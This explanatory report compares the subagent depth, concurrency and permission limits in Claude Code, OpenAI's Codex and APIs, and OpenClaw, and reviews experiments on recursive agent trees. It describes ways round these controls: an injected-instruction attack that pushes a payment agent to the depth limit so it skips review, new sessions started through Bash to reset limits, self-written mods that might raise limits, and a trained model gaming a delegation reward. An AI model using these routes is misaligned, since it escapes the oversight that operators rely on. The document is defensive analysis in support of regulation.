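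Keeping back 1/64 of the gas makes the auction attack much harder. An attacker can still call the auction with too little gas for the refund. But if the refund needs 30,000 gas and 63/64 of the auction's gas is not enough, the auction has less than 30,000/63, or about 476 gas, left. That is usually too little to delete the debt, so the auction fails too and Ethereum reverses the auction's changes.

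Gas also limits the whole tree of calls. A contract that gives gas to another has that much less for itself, so all the contracts in a transaction share one allowance. If they have 5.5 million gas and each call uses at least 700, they can make at most 7,857 calls, whether in a long chain or a wide tree. A token budget divided among AI agents could work similarly.

An attack like the one on Ethereum's old call depth limit could plausibly work against agents. Suppose a company requires its payment agent to launch a new subagent to review every transfer. An attacker might get the payment agent started in the deepest permitted layer, perhaps by planting instructions in a document, so that it cannot launch the reviewer. If the harness then lets the payment agent review its own work, the depth limit has removed a safeguard. The harness should instead block any transfer that cannot be reviewed by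 a new subagent.

Ethereum's gas limits are harder to avoid and easier to check than limits on agents. A contract's code can run only where the network's gas rules apply, whereas an agent might start work on a service that charges a different account, so the cost would not count against the first budget. Anyone can also rerun an Ethereum transaction and check that it stayed within its gas allowance. An outsider usually cannot do this with an agent's run, because the model may take different actions the second time and the original records are on the company's machines. But the gas allowance covers only one transaction, and a person with enough money can submit another, just as a new run of agents starts with a fresh limit.

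## Claude Code: a depth limit changed three times in 2026

Anthropic changed the default depth limit in Claude Code three times in 2026 through ordinary software updates and didn't explain all of the changes, whereas Ethereum changed its handling of call depth through a public proposal that gave the reasoning and the arithmetic. The Claude Code manual does describe the limits, their exemptions and the permission rules in enough detail to work out what they would guarantee.

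### From one layer to five, back to one, then to three

Until June 2026, the root agent in Claude Code could start subagents, but they couldn't start their own. The blogger JessYT explains in *Claude Code Subagents Can Now Spawn Their Own Subagents* that if a task needed splitting further, the root agent had to hand out every piece itself. Around 10 June, Anthropic released version 2.1.172, which let subagents start others down to depth 5. In its summary of that week's releases, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*, Anthropic describes the cap as a way "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

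A limit of five layers could not do much to prevent that, because Claude Code did not yet limit how many subagents could run at once. If each agent started three others, the tree could reach 363 subagents, and with five each it could reach 3,905. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, the official manual still ruled out nesting in three places after the release had allowed it, so anyone who relied on the manual would have believed the limit was one layer.

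About three weeks later, Anthropic made subagents run in the background by default (Anthropic, *Week 27 · June 29*, 2026). A root agent that doesn't have to wait for one subagent to finish can start another, so a single request could now easily produce many at once.

Version 2.1.217, released in July, turned nesting off by default and introduced the limit of 20 concurrent subagents. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), an article from a Japanese IT company, explains that the new limit stops a single message from launching an unlimited number of background agents. Turning nesting off probably had the same purpose.

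By November, Anthropic's manual gave a default of three layers, without a reason for the change. The change probably came between late July and mid-August, because it is not among the additions and changes in Anthropic's changelog from 19 August to 10 November. However, it could be among the minor fixes and improvements, which the changelog lists separately. Anthropic may have changed the default because the limit of 20 applies to the whole session, so extra layers no longer let more subagents run at once. If the root agent fills all 20 slots, none of its subagents can start another, even though the depth limit would allow two more layers.

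| When | Version | Default depth limit | Subagents running at once | Largest tree if each agent starts five |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Before June 2026 | Before 2.1.172 | 1 | No limit | 5 |
| June 2026 | 2.1.172 | 5 | No limit | 3,905 |
| July 2026 | 2.1.217 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| November 2026 | Manual covering versions up to 2.1.314 | 3 | 20 | 155 |

This history only partly supports one argument for a flat ban, which is that companies will keep raising their limits. Anthropic cut the limit from five layers to one after about six weeks, and the present limit is lower than the first one it tried. But a developer who only installed updates would have worked under three different limits within a few months. If a regulator had approved Claude Code with its default settings in May, the approval would have covered a very different product by mid-June. A rule would therefore have to specify the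 number rather than refer to the developer's default.

### Withholding the tool at the depth limit

Claude Code enforces the depth limit by controlling which tools a subagent has. Each request the harness sends to the model lists the tools the model may call. For a subagent at depth 1 or 2, that list can include the Agent tool. At depth 3, the harness normally leaves Agent out, even if the developer's definition of the subagent names it. If the model tried to call Agent anyway, perhaps because of instructions on a web page, the harness would have no such tool to run.

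A fork receives exactly the same tools as its parent, so it still has the Agent tool at the depth limit, but any attempt to use it there returns an error. Anthropic probably keeps the tool in place to save money. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Anthropic notes that a fork can reuse its parent's stored text because the two have identical instructions and tools. Removing Agent would make their tools differ. A fork also can't start another fork at any depth.

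The concurrency limit has to use an error too. A subagent's depth never changes, so the harness can provide or withhold the tool at the start. But the number of running subagents keeps changing, so the harness can only check it when the model makes a call. Both methods stop the launch, but after an error the model can see that something blocked it and might look for another way to do the same thing. Withholding the tool gives it less reason to look.

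A developer could instead write "Do this work yourself and do not delegate" in a subagent's instructions. This is more flexible because the instructions could, for example, allow delegation only when a task involves more than ten files. But if a model obeyed 99% of the time and had 100 independent opportunities to delegate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Withholding the tool doesn't depend on the model's obedience, and an outsider could confirm it by checking the list of tools in each request.

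However, this blocks only one way to start an agent. Background subagents can keep access to Bash, which lets them start a new Claude Code session with one command. Both limits apply within a session, so the new session would probably begin at depth 0 with all 20 slots free. According to Anthropic's changelog for 3 November, sessions that run inside other sessions now have their own ID and transcript by default on servers that companies run themselves. An auditor who examined only the first session's records could therefore miss part of the tree of agents.

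The command still has to pass Claude Code's permission checks, and a developer can block it or withhold Bash. A rule based on depth would need to require one of these restrictions, or require the harness to pass the current depth to any session an agent starts.

### Agents the concurrency limit doesn't stop

The limit of 20 applies only when the model starts a subagent with the Agent tool. Claude Code has several other ways to run agents, and each has a different rule.

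| Kind of agent | Limit on how many run at once |
| :- | :- |
| Subagents started with the Agent tool | 20 per session by default |
| The same subagents in an ultracode session | No limit |
| Forks that a user starts by command | They take up slots, but the limit never blocks them |
| Finished subagents that resume work | They take up slots without a check |
| Workflow agents | A separate limit for each workflow, which a user can raise to as many as 256 |
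| Teammates | A separate limit, with no number in the subagent manual |
| Agents that run automatic checks, called hooks | 24 per session, plus up to 12 that have waited for a turn longer than their time limit |

Ultracode is the widest exemption. Users turn this mode on from the menu that sets how much effort the model puts into a task. Until late September, it forced a very high effort level, but Anthropic then made it a separate switch that works at any level. According to the manual, ultracode sessions are exempt only from the concurrency limit, so the depth limit still applies. But a depth limit alone doesn't cap the number of agents, so an ultracode session can have any number of them, both at one moment and over the whole run.

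Workflows are scripts that the model writes to coordinate many agents. When Anthropic introduced them in late May, it described them as running "dozens to hundreds of subagents". In September it added a setting that raises the number of agents a workflow can run at once, up to 256. Three days later it lowered the guideline for a medium-sized workflow from 15 agents to 10. The guideline is probably a better indication of normal use, but only the setting would matter for a guarantee. The setting applies to each workflow separately, so two workflows at the maximum could run 512 agents between them. The harness does not give ordinary subagents the Workflow tool, so they cannot start workflows of their own. A fork receives its parent's tools unfiltered, so it may keep the Workflow tool.

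Teammates are agents in a coordinated team of sessions that the root agent starts and supervises. If a user has turned on agent teams in an interactive session, the model can name a new agent when it calls the Agent tool, and may do so without asking. The harness then usually starts that agent as a teammate instead of an ordinary subagent, and a different limit applies. The model can therefore affect which limit applies to an agent by filling in one optional field. Teammates also keep tools for scheduling later work, which ordinary subagents do not have.

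Claude Code also has no limit on the total number of instances, and a subagent with the messaging tool can resume a finished subagent without involving the root agent. But if the user stopped a subagent by hand, a message from the model cannot restart it until the user resumes it.

These exemptions are reasonable in a product whose limits are mainly meant to prevent accidents and surprise bills. A user who starts a fork by command has chosen to do so, and one who turns on ultracode presumably wants more agents. But the exemptions make the limit of 20 a poor basis for a legal guarantee. A substitute for a ban would need a single count of every process in which a model acts with tools, whatever the product calls it.

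### Who can change the limits

A user can change either limit with an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the system around it. The concurrency variable accepts any positive whole number. Users can store these variables in a settings file, and Claude's file-editing tools prompt for permission before changing such files. This gives some protection against an agent that tries to raise its own limit, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a larger tree of agents.

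Companies can impose tighter controls on their employees. In October Anthropic introduced mods, which are plugins that can change how the harness behaves. A mod can inspect each attempt to start an agent and refuse it, and since 6 October this has included workflow agents. A company could add the missing limit on total instances by writing a mod that counts every launch and refuses any after the 100th, for example. Administrators can also use a mod to stop users from exceeding an organisation's setting.

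But Claude can also write mods. From 9 November, mods that Claude writes during a session turn on without asking the user in auto mode, where a classifier approves actions for the user, and in the mode that skips permission prompts. Mods can also set environment variables, though it is unclear from the changelog whether these include the ones for depth and concurrency. If they do, an agent could raise its own limit without a person's approval. Anthropic could prevent this by letting mods lower the two values but not raise them. It already has a similar rule for another setting, which mods can turn off but not back on.

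This makes Claude Code's harness less like an operating system's kernel, which stops a program from overwriting its own limit. Besides the version number and the settings file, an outside auditor would also need to know which mods were active and what they changed. Some behaviour depends on feature flags, settings that Claude Code fetches from a server, so two copies of the same version may behave differently.

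### How a subagent gets its permission mode

Permissions in Claude Code depend on an agent's tools and its permission mode, which determines what it may do without asking the user. In default mode, the harness prompts the user before actions that need approval. In acceptEdits mode, it allows file edits in the project automatically. In dontAsk mode, it blocks any action that would otherwise require a prompt. In plan mode, the agent can explore but not make changes. In bypassPermissions mode, the harness skips nearly all prompts.

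A developer can choose a mode in a subagent's definition, but the root agent's mode determines whether the harness uses it.

| Root agent's mode | Subagent's mode | Can it be looser than the root's? | Can it be stricter? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| bypassPermissions, acceptEdits or auto | Same as the root's | No | No |
| plan | plan | No | Slightly, by refusing actions instead of asking |
| default or dontAsk | The one in its definition, except bypassPermissions | Yes | Yes |

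The rule for bypassPermissions is the clearest case of attenuation, because a subagent can skip permission prompts only if the root agent can. Anthropic says this protection requires version 2.1.267, released in early September, so in earlier versions a subagent's definition could apparently turn off prompts that still applied to the root agent.

The other modes do not follow attenuation as closely. Suppose a company runs its root agent in dontAsk mode, so that the harness refuses any file edit the company has not explicitly allowed. A subagent whose definition specifies acceptEdits can still edit files in the project without asking. The root agent can then delegate an edit that it could not make itself.

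The harness also ignores some settings meant to make a subagent stricter. A developer might put a research subagent in plan mode so that it cannot change anything. But if the root agent is in auto mode, the subagent runs in auto mode too, whatever its definition says, and the developer has to restrict its tools instead. This affects many users, because Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default in August, and in late September Anthropic extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan and provider.

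Auto mode applies the root agent's rules to each subagent's actions, and its classifier reviews a subagent's work before the root agent receives the report. But the classifier now makes most of the decisions that users used to make. Under a ban with an exception for "explicit human approval", a company would have to argue that choosing auto mode once counts as approving everything the classifier later allows.

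### Tools and approvals that spread beyond one agent

A subagent inherits the root agent's tools, except for a few that the harness removes, unless its definition lists specific tools. This seems to hold even if the subagent's immediate parent has fewer tools. For example, a reviewer that can only read files and start subagents could start a general-purpose subagent, which has every tool available to subagents, including those for editing files. This may be why the manual advises developers to withhold the Agent tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only.

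A developer might try to prevent this by listing the types of subagent the reviewer may start. The harness enforces such a list for a root agent but ignores it in a subagent's definition, so a subagent whose list names only one type can still start any type the session permits.

A subagent can also receive tools that the root agent lacks. Claude Code can connect to tool servers, which are programs that give an agent access to something else, such as a web browser or a company database. A subagent's definition can include a server that only that subagent may use. In the manual's example, a testing subagent can control a browser while the root agent cannot. This saves space in the root agent's context, which would otherwise contain descriptions of tools it doesn't use. But the root agent can still use the browser indirectly by giving the subagent a task, so it can do more than its own list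 of tools shows.

Anthropic has limited how such servers can be added. Since 20 August, the harness has loaded a server from a project's subagent definition only if the user has marked that folder as trusted. This helps protect users who download a project containing a malicious definition. Definitions that come with plugins cannot add servers or set a permission mode, and a company's list of blocked servers also applies to subagents.

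Approvals can spread from a subagent to the whole tree. When a background subagent needs permission, the harness shows the request in the main session with the subagent's name. The user can approve only that action or allow it for the rest of the session, in which case the approval also covers the root agent and the other subagents. A user might let a careful reviewer subagent run a command repeatedly without realising that 19 other subagents could now run it too. Attenuation only lets permissions pass down from parent to child, but here a subagent's request can give its parent a permission the parent lacked.

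Anthropic is stricter about approvals from other agents. In the same week it introduced nesting, it stopped treating messages from other agents as carrying the user's authority. An agent's message can now direct a subagent's work, but it cannot answer a permission prompt or change the subagent's permission settings. Without this rule, a subagent could have asked another agent for the approval it needed.

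These exceptions depart from strict attenuation, although the extra access arguably comes from the person who writes the definition or answers the prompt, not from the model. That is a sensible way to design a coding tool. But the distinction between the person and the model is not firm, because Claude can write subagent definitions, and the harness normally uses a changed definition within seconds. Editing the folder that contains them requires permission, but a user can grant that for the whole session.

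To state in advance what a tree of agents could access, a developer would have to list the root agent's tools and every server in every available agent definition. The developer would also have to prevent changes to those definitions during the run and assume that each lasting approval applies to every agent. Deny rules, which block a tool or a particular command, are easier to rely on because they apply to the root agent and all its subagents. A company that wanted no delegation could deny the Agent tool, but it would also need to block the commands that start a new session.

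## OpenAI and OpenClaw: limits for the whole tree and limits for each parent

Claude Code counts running subagents across a session, but other developers count them differently. OpenAI's Responses API, the service through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models, applies one limit to the whole agent tree. By default, it allows three subagents to be active at once. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can direct from chat apps, gives each parent its own limit. The default is five subagents per parent, and OpenClaw's default settings together allow 3,905 to be active at once.

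### How the defaults changed in 2026

OpenAI's coding agent Codex started with strict limits. In June 2026 OpenAI's manual gave a default depth limit of 1 and a limit of six open threads, where a thread is one agent's conversation. *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, a change to Codex's public source code, made the depth limit a setting instead of a fixed number. It also contains the check that enforces the limit. When a new agent's depth reaches the limit, the harness switches off the feature that lets that agent work with other agents.

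By September the depth setting no longer appeared in OpenAI's list of Codex settings. The thread limit remained under a new name, and Codex sets it if the user doesn't. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, quotes the spawning tool's description in a newer version of Codex: each spawned agent has "the ability to spawn its own subagents". If the quotation is accurate, Codex probably no longer stops at one layer by default.

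OpenAI also let Codex delegate in more situations. In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, instructions in a project's files could also trigger them. In ChatGPT Work, which runs subagents on OpenAI's servers, the model can start them on its own initiative at the highest effort setting. A user's direct request comes fairly close to the "explicit human approval" in the Beijing statement, but a file that a colleague wrote months earlier is much weaker evidence of it.

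OpenClaw's limits loosened even more. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* listed a default depth of 1, up to five active children per parent and a global limit of eight running subagents. According to OpenClaw's later manual, by October the default depth was 5, the highest value the setting accepts, and the limit of eight applied to each parent separately.

OpenAI uses another design in its Agents API, which runs longer sessions for developers. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *multi agent*, gives a default limit of six subagents at once, not counting the main agent.

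| Product | Date of manual | Default depth limit | Default limit on agents at once |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads |
| Codex | September 2026 | None listed | Codex chooses a number for each session |
| Responses API | November 2026 | None | 3 active subagents in the whole tree |
| Agents API | October 2026 | None listed | 6 running subagents |
| OpenClaw | May 2026 | 1 | 5 active children per parent, 8 running overall |
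| OpenClaw | October 2026 | 5 | 5 active children per parent |

None of these settings caps the total number of subagents over a run. The Responses API counts subagents that are taking a turn, whereas Codex, according to its June manual, counts open threads. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a user on OpenAI's forum quotes Codex explaining that it had reached the limit and was clearing out completed workers before starting another. This was a nuisance for the user, but if a finished agent counts toward the limit until someone closes it, resuming it cannot push the number above the limit, as it can in Claude Code.

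### One code review under each design

Suppose a company wants to review a program with five components of five files each. The root agent could start 25 reviewers itself, one for each file. It could also start five leads, one for each component. Each lead would then start five reviewers and combine their findings. The second arrangement uses 30 subagents in two layers.

Codex's June defaults allow only the first arrangement. Six reviewers can work at once, so the reviews take five rounds, or 50 minutes, and the root agent has to read all 25 reports.

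With the Responses API's default limit of three, the same arrangement takes nine rounds, or 90 minutes. The API also permits leads, but they may block or slow the job. If a lead counts toward the limit while it waits for its reviewers, three leads would reach the limit and none of them could start a reviewer. Running one lead at a time would leave room for two reviewers, so each component would take three rounds and the whole job 150 minutes. On the same assumption, a chain of agents that each wait for the next could have only three layers. A limit on the whole tree can therefore discourage deep trees without forbidding them.

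OpenClaw's October defaults allow the five leads and 25 reviewers to be active together, and the reviews take ten minutes. In May, a user who raised the depth limit to 2 could also have had 30 active subagents, but the global limit allowed only eight to run at a time, so the reviews would have taken four rounds.

| Design | Arrangement | Active at once | Subagents in total | Time for the reviews |
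| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Codex, June 2026 | 25 reviewers under the root | 6 | 25 | 50 minutes |
| Responses API | 25 reviewers under the root | 3 | 25 | 90 minutes |
| Responses API | One lead at a time, with two reviewers | 3 | 30 | 150 minutes |
| OpenClaw, May 2026, depth raised to 2 | Five leads with five reviewers each | 30, of which 8 run | 30 | 40 minutes |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | Five leads with five reviewers each | 30 | 30 | 10 minutes |

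These times exclude the work of combining the findings, and they hold only if the agents divide the job sensibly. If every agent instead split its task into five whenever it could, OpenClaw would have 155 active subagents with three layers and 3,905 with all five, including 3,125 in the bottom layer. The Responses API would still run only three at a time, though the total could keep growing as long as the run continued.

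Codex's June defaults would prevent the reviewers from splitting their work, but the root agent could keep starting more reviewers. OpenAI's June manual describes an experimental tool that reads a spreadsheet and starts one subagent for each row. A spreadsheet with 1,000 rows would produce 1,000 subagents, all at depth 1.

In one day, three active subagents can do at most 72 hours of work between them, and six can do 144. OpenClaw's default limits allow up to 93,720 hours. A spending cap or the model provider's usage limits would probably stop a run long before that, but neither is part of OpenClaw's limits on nesting.

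### Why the method of counting matters

Raising a limit on the whole tree by one allows one more active agent, but raising a limit on each parent has an effect that multiplies at every layer. With five layers, the most that OpenClaw's settings accept, raising its limit from five children per parent to six would lift the ceiling from 3,905 active subagents to 9,330. Raising it to 20, the highest value accepted, would lift the ceiling to 3,368,420. OpenClaw also limits each parent to eight running children, which would slow such a tree unless the user raised that limit too. By default, this second limit has no effect because a parent can have only five active children.

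According to OpenClaw's manual, the limit on children prevents runaway fan-out "from a single orchestrator", and it does that well. But to work out how many agents a system can run, users have to combine that limit with the depth limit and assume that parents outlast their children. In the Responses API, a single setting determines how many agents can run.

When a limit covers the whole tree, one busy branch can take every place and leave others waiting, just as a runaway program can use up a user's whole allowance of processes. The Responses API has no maximum for this setting, so a developer can request a million active subagents, subject to any other limits OpenAI applies. OpenClaw's settings do have fixed maximums, but they are far too high to reassure a regulator. A rule meant to replace a ban would need to count agents across the whole tree, as OpenAI does, and add a maximum that the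 developer cannot raise.

Even then, the count would cover only the agents that one harness starts. According to OpenClaw's May manual, an OpenClaw agent can start a session in another harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. That harness then applies its own limits. If five OpenClaw children each ran a Claude Code session with the default limit of 20 subagents, they could have 100 more subagents in total, and OpenClaw probably wouldn't count any of them.

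### Tools and permissions

In the Responses API, all agents in a tree share the request's model and tools, so a tester three layers down can call everything the root can. There is no attenuation by default, but developers can add it for functions they define, such as one that issues refunds. When an agent calls one, OpenAI's servers pass the call to the developer's application, which runs the function and returns the result. The response identifies the agent that made each call by its path, so the application could issue refunds only for /root and refuse every subagent. The model can't change this check unless it has access to the machine that runs the application. The check doesn't cover tools that OpenAI runs itself, such as web search.

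The Agents API builds in a version of this restriction. Its subagents inherit the main agent's tool servers and their credentials, but cannot call the developer's functions. A developer can therefore reserve a sensitive action for the main agent by making it a function. This works only if the subagents cannot perform the same action with a command, since they share the main agent's files and command-line tools.

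Codex uses a sandbox to restrict what an agent's commands can reach on the computer. A subagent inherits its parent's sandbox policy, and a developer can define a stricter one for a particular type of subagent, such as a read-only reviewer. But if the user changes permissions during a session, Codex applies the changes to new subagents even when their definitions specify something else. A user who loosened permissions to finish one task would apparently also loosen them for a reviewer launched afterward. If a subagent needs a new approval and no person is available to give it, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent.

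Like Claude Code, OpenClaw withholds the tools for starting and checking on subagents from agents in the deepest permitted layer. It also blocks an agent in a sandbox from starting one outside it. Credentials are less restricted, because every subagent can fall back on a shared set of logins, and no setting prevents this.

When OpenClaw starts a subagent, it records the agent's role and which other agents it may control. According to the May manual, this kept a restored session from accidentally regaining the power to start others. By October, the recorded role only showed where an agent came from, and the current depth limit determined its tools. If a user raises the limit from 2 to 3 during a run, existing agents at depth 2 gain the spawning tools. Lowering the limit takes those tools away, which would help someone trying to stop a tree from growing. But because the limit can change during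 a run, an auditor cannot rely on the one that applied at the start.

### Finding and stopping agents

Agents in the Responses API can list the agents in their tree, along with each one's latest task, and can interrupt one another. But an interrupted agent keeps its context, and a new task can restart it. The models themselves use these controls, so a person needs another way to stop the agents reliably.

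A developer could withhold the results of function calls. When the developer's application uses ordinary web requests, the response ends once every active agent has finished or is waiting for a function result, and the waiting agents resume only when the application sends another request. The application could check the tree at each of these pauses and decline to continue. With a persistent connection, which OpenAI recommends for long-running work or work that uses many tools, one agent can resume while others are still running, so the whole tree may never pause. With either kind of connection, agents that use only OpenAI's own tools don't need to wait for the application.

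The Agents API gives an outsider more to examine. Its log records when each subagent starts and which agent requested it, and a developer can trace any command to the agent that ran it. The log can omit messages between agents, but the saved history includes each subagent's work.

Codex users can switch between agents with the /agent command or ask the main agent to stop a subagent. Some code editors also have a panel with a button that stops every running subagent. The web version of ChatGPT Work lists subagents but has no control for stopping a particular one. OpenAI's September manual still describes the /agent command, but a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, that it doesn't work with subagents in the newer version of Codex.

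The local records may also have become less useful. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, that since June the newer version has encrypted the tasks and messages that agents send one another, leaving the readable field in the local record blank. If so, a company could still count its subagents to check a limit on numbers, but to check a rule about each agent's purpose, it would need another source showing what the agent's parent had asked it to do.

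OpenClaw gives users the most direct controls. According to its May manual, they could list the subagents in a session, read their logs or kill one by its identifier, which also stopped its children. In the October manual, cancelling a subagent still cancels those below it. If a user resets a conversation and OpenClaw cannot cancel every unfinished subagent, it reports the failure before clearing anything, so the user knows to look for agents that may still be running. OpenClaw itself also records each subagent's parent, and an agent cannot supply or change that record through a tool call. An outside check on the size of a tree would need this kind of record, because a model that could name its own parent could also place itself in another tree.

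### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI explained in its June manual why Codex's default depth is 1. It warned that, with a higher limit, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. The thread limit would still cap the number of open agents, but OpenAI added that this "doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion".

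That argument seems to apply to the Responses API too, since a limit of three active subagents doesn't prevent a long and expensive run. Where OpenAI states that the API has no fixed limit on the depth or total number of subagents, it doesn't explain why Codex differs and only recommends the default of three for most tasks. Elsewhere in the guide, it warns that subagents can increase token use.

When OpenAI explains the Codex limit, it cites cost, speed and predictability, and does not mention self-replication or loss of control. The September manual omits both the setting and the warning. A company that adopts a limit to save its customers money has little reason to keep it once its customers want larger trees and can afford them. The history of Codex and OpenClaw is therefore stronger evidence than Claude Code's history that companies will loosen their limits over time.

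### How common such limits are

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. He identifies tools for delegating work to subagents as a theme across several parts of the designs. But none of the 12 features he compares is a limit on spawning, so his comparison is a poor basis for estimating how common such limits are.

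The survey does show that many agents can work without a model that decides how much work to start. In nine of the 13, the model chooses its tools and directs the work, but in others ordinary code sets the sequence. Agentless, for example, runs a fixed series of ten stages. By default it asks the model for 20 candidate repairs, then chooses among them by majority vote. The model cannot raise that number, which anyone can find in the code. Prometheus nests its stages at least four layers deep, but its code determines when one stage leads to another. A developer who needs a firm guarantee could use such a design, though the system would adapt less well to an unusual task.

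Rombaut also cites Galster and colleagues, who studied 2,926 software projects and found that developers rarely configure subagents. If developers also rarely change the numerical limits, most runs use the company's defaults.

Rombaut recorded the exact version of each program and supported every claim about its design with a file and line number, so that others could verify it. As one part of an outside check, an inspector could confirm Codex's depth limit in the same way. Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source code, and the Responses API enforces its limit on OpenAI's servers, where customers cannot inspect the code. For either one, an inspector would need the company's cooperation or would have to test the limit by trying to exceed it.

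## Experiments with recursive agents: what deeper and wider trees gain

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a ban on spawning would limit what agents can do, because a single agent often can't do the same work as one with subagents, especially when a task involves more text than fits in one context window. Most of the measured benefit comes from the first layer of subagents, and far fewer experiments have tested a second or third layer.

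### One agent against a tree of agents

Oolong is a benchmark of questions about documents in which almost every line affects the answer. For example, an agent might have to find the most common label among 1,772 entries that fill 536,000 tokens. An agent working alone tends to write a script that searches for keywords, which is a poor substitute for reading each entry.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested a harness in which the root agent can write a script that starts a subagent for each entry or group of entries. Each subagent has a full set of tools and may start subagents of its own, down to a default depth of 3. On 199 Oolong questions, with documents of up to 4 million tokens, the harness scored 81.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5. That was 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 14.8) above the 71.8% that Codex had scored with the same model in an earlier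 study. In that study, GPT-5 had scored 59.2% when it received each document whole. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness scored 89.8%.

The researchers took the Codex score from the earlier study instead of running Codex again, and they did not measure what their own runs cost. They expect the largest recurring cost to come from subagents rereading the text they share. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the root agent spawned subagents on every question or on all but a few.

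As with Claude Code's workflows, a limit on the model's direct tool calls would not cover agents that a script starts. One call can run a script that launches thousands of subagents, so the harness would have to check each launch the script makes.

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to delegate to new instances of themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For comparison, they also trained the same models to work alone. They tested both versions on a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, questions about long game transcripts (Oolong-Real), and research questions that need a chain of web searches (DeepDive).

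| Task | Score alone | Score with subagents | Steps, alone and with subagents | Seconds, alone and with subagents |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Crafting game, all levels | 73% | 96% | 54 and 115 | 35.7 and 19.8 |
| Crafting game, hard level | 20% | 88% | 252 and 694 | 180.0 and 73.3 |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3% | 32.0% | 7.1 and 61.5 | 12.6 and 175.4 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5.2 and 121.2 | 13.3 and 233.0 |

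The step counts and times cover only tasks on which both versions had some success. Subagents saved time in the crafting game because 84% of the launches ran in parallel. On DeepDive, where each search depends on the last, under 2% of launches did, and the tree took about 18 times as long as the single agent.

Extra memory explains only part of the gain. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the context window to 8,000 tokens, the single agent solved 24% of the crafting tasks and the tree solved 95%. But the tree also did better in the results in the table, where the window was large enough for every crafting task. The researchers suggest that subtasks gave the model easier problems to practise on and more frequent feedback. If so, some of the improvement comes from the training and might remain if the trained model worked alone. The models were small, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, so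 larger ones may need less help.

### A wide tree: Moonshot AI's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, offers a much wider tree than the default settings of Claude Code or Codex allow. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* reports that Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls. In one demonstration, the model started 100 subagents to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. Moonshot claims the swarm finishes tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. All the subagents are at depth 1, so a ban on deeper nesting would not affect the swarm.

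Moonshot trained only the root agent and ran the subagents on a fixed, older version of the model. Root agents in such systems tend to work through subtasks one at a time even when they could run them in parallel, a problem Moonshot calls "Serial Collapse". To prevent this, the company used a reward with three parts, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives as

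r = r_perf + λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish

The first part rewards a good result, the second rewards parallel work, and the third apparently rewards subtasks that finish. Moonshot reduced the weights λ1 and λ2 during training, so the quality of the result counted most by the end. Moonshot has not published the full method, which makes its findings hard to reproduce.

Rewarding a model for delegating can easily produce too many subagents. Gandhi and colleagues gave each agent a bonus of 0.4 times the share of its children that succeeded. An agent that solved its own task and had three successes among four children would earn 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. They then tried basing the bonus on the number of successful children, so an agent with 20 trivial subtasks could earn 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9. The model learned to launch more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed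 after 40 rounds of training. The harness's limits on depth and steps per agent didn't prevent this, but a cap on total instances would have.

Moonshot's own speed-up suggests that a moderate concurrency limit would give up little. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest can't, n subagents make the whole job faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose the claimed factor of 4.5 came from 100 subagents. Then p is about 0.786, and the same job would run at these speeds under other limits:

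| Subagents at once | Speed compared with one agent |
| -: | -: |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 4.6 |

Claude Code's default limit of 20 would keep most of the benefit, and OpenAI's default of three would keep less than half of the 4.5. The calculation assumes that the parallel work divides evenly and that coordination takes no time. A task that can be split almost completely into parallel work, such as the search for YouTube creators, would gain more from 100 subagents.

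Moonshot nevertheless raised the maximum to 300 subagents in Kimi K2.6. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports 4,000 steps for each subagent, whereas *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports 4,000 coordinated steps for the whole swarm. The second account is more plausible, because the 1,500 steps reported for K2.5 also covered the whole swarm.

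Moonshot AI's website, *Kimi AI with K3*, offers Swarm alongside Kimi K3, a model from July 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro followed in October and that Moonshot planned to release its weights on 4 November. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it in another harness, with a different limit on subagents or none.

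Independent tests also find that the number of subagents is a poor guide to speed. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents different models kept running at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes this to how well the root agent divides the work and avoids waiting or repetition.

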